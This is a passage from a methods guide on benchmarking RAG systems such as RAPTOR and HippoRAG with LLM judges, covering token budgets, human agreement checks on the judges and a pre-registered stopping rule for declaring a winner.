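| Head-to-head judging of the top three | 1,800 | 3.0 million |
| Both stages | 4,200 | 4.8 million |
| Fixed baseline for eight systems, both orders | 4,200 | 7.0 million |
| Full round robin, both orders | 16,800 | 28.0 million |

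The plan uses about a sixth of the tokens of a full round robin. If the evaluator has to build the topic sets at 18,500 tokens each, the total rises to 10.4 million tokens. That is more than a fixed baseline would use, but well under half the round robin's total.

If each report is 10,000 tokens long, the two-stage plan would use about 60 million tokens for the reports alone, and a round robin would use 336 million. The saving is about the same, as long as the judge checks all the topics in one call.

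The main risk is that the first stage eliminates a system that would have won the second. In ASTRA-QA's results, the top three systems by F1 were HiRAG, RAPTOR and HippoRAG. If only those three had advanced, RAPTOR would have won the second stage on comprehensiveness, even though ArchRAG, fifth by F1, beat all three. The loss on that criterion would have been small, because ArchRAG won only 52% of its comparisons with RAPTOR. The loss on diversity would have been larger, because ArchRAG won 76% with the answers in one order and 61% in the other.

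To reduce this risk, the evaluator can compare each of the five eliminated systems with the third-placed system on 50 random questions, in both orders, and promote any that win at least half. This uses another 0.8 million tokens. It probably would have promoted ArchRAG, which beat HippoRAG in about 55% of comparisons, although 50 questions are too few to guarantee it.

The finalists are likely to be close, so a second judge from a different model family is worth the extra 3.0 million tokens. Together with the check on eliminated systems, this brings the total to about 8.7 million. A pilot on 30 pairs will show whether either judge depends too much on the order of the answers. When Chen and colleagues had eight judges compare medical reviews, the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts ranged from 21% to 56%.

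The evaluator should also decide in advance what to do if the two stages disagree. If coverage is the main aim, the topic score determines the winner, and the head-to-head result shows whether that answer has other serious weaknesses. The judge should give separate verdicts on organisation and clarity so that the second stage doesn't repeat the first.

### A small human check

People should check both the topic verdicts and the head-to-head verdicts. To check the topic verdicts, someone can read 20 answers spread across the systems and mark which topics each one covers. With 17 topics per question, this gives 340 verdicts to compare with the judge's. The same person should also note any correct and relevant points in the answers that are missing from the topic list.

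Errors matter mainly if they favour one system. If the judge wrongly credits 10% of topics for one system and 2% for another, the evaluator should reword the topics involved and score all eight systems again, which would use another 1.8 million tokens.

To check the head-to-head verdicts, two people can each compare the three pairs of finalists on 20 random questions, which makes 60 comparisons per person. They should see the answers in random order, without the systems' names, the topic scores or the judge's verdicts. If the judge agrees with one person on 70% of the comparisons, the 95% interval for their agreement is roughly 58% to 82%. This is precise enough to detect a judge that is close to guessing, but not to choose between two reasonably good judges.

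If the two people agree with each other on only 65% of pairs, the finalists may be equally good, or the criteria may be too vague.

Reading roughly 20 pairs on which the topic score and the head-to-head judge disagree can also reveal a missing topic, a preference for length or a real difference in style. The evaluator should leave these pairs out of the agreement rate because they are harder than a random sample.

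### When to stop

Without a stopping rule, an evaluator can keep adding questions until the system they prefer happens to be ahead. The rule should specify the number of questions, the size of lead that matters and how many times the evaluator may look at the results.

The second stage of the plan could use this rule:

1. Compare the finalists on all 300 questions with both judges.
2. Declare a winner between two systems if both judges prefer it and each judge's interval for the balanced win rate excludes 50%.
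3. If there is no winner, add 300 new questions once and repeat the test on all 600.
4. If there is still no winner, report a tie and choose on cost, speed or another practical difference.

Because the rule allows the results to be checked twice, each check should use a 97.5% interval instead of the usual 95%. If two systems are equal, this leaves at most about a 5% chance that random differences between questions will produce a false winner. With 300 questions, a win rate of about 56.5% is always enough to exclude 50%, and with 600 the figure falls to about 54.6%. Requiring both judges to agree gives some protection against a preference that only one of them has.

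RAPTOR's lead over HippoRAG would not pass this test. RAPTOR won 53% of comparisons on 200 questions and led by 1.1 F1 points, and neither result is a good reason to prefer it. Judging three finalists on the extra 300 questions with two judges would use about 6 million tokens, not counting those needed to generate each system's new answers. If the team would be equally happy with either system, it can stop after the first 300 questions and save the money.
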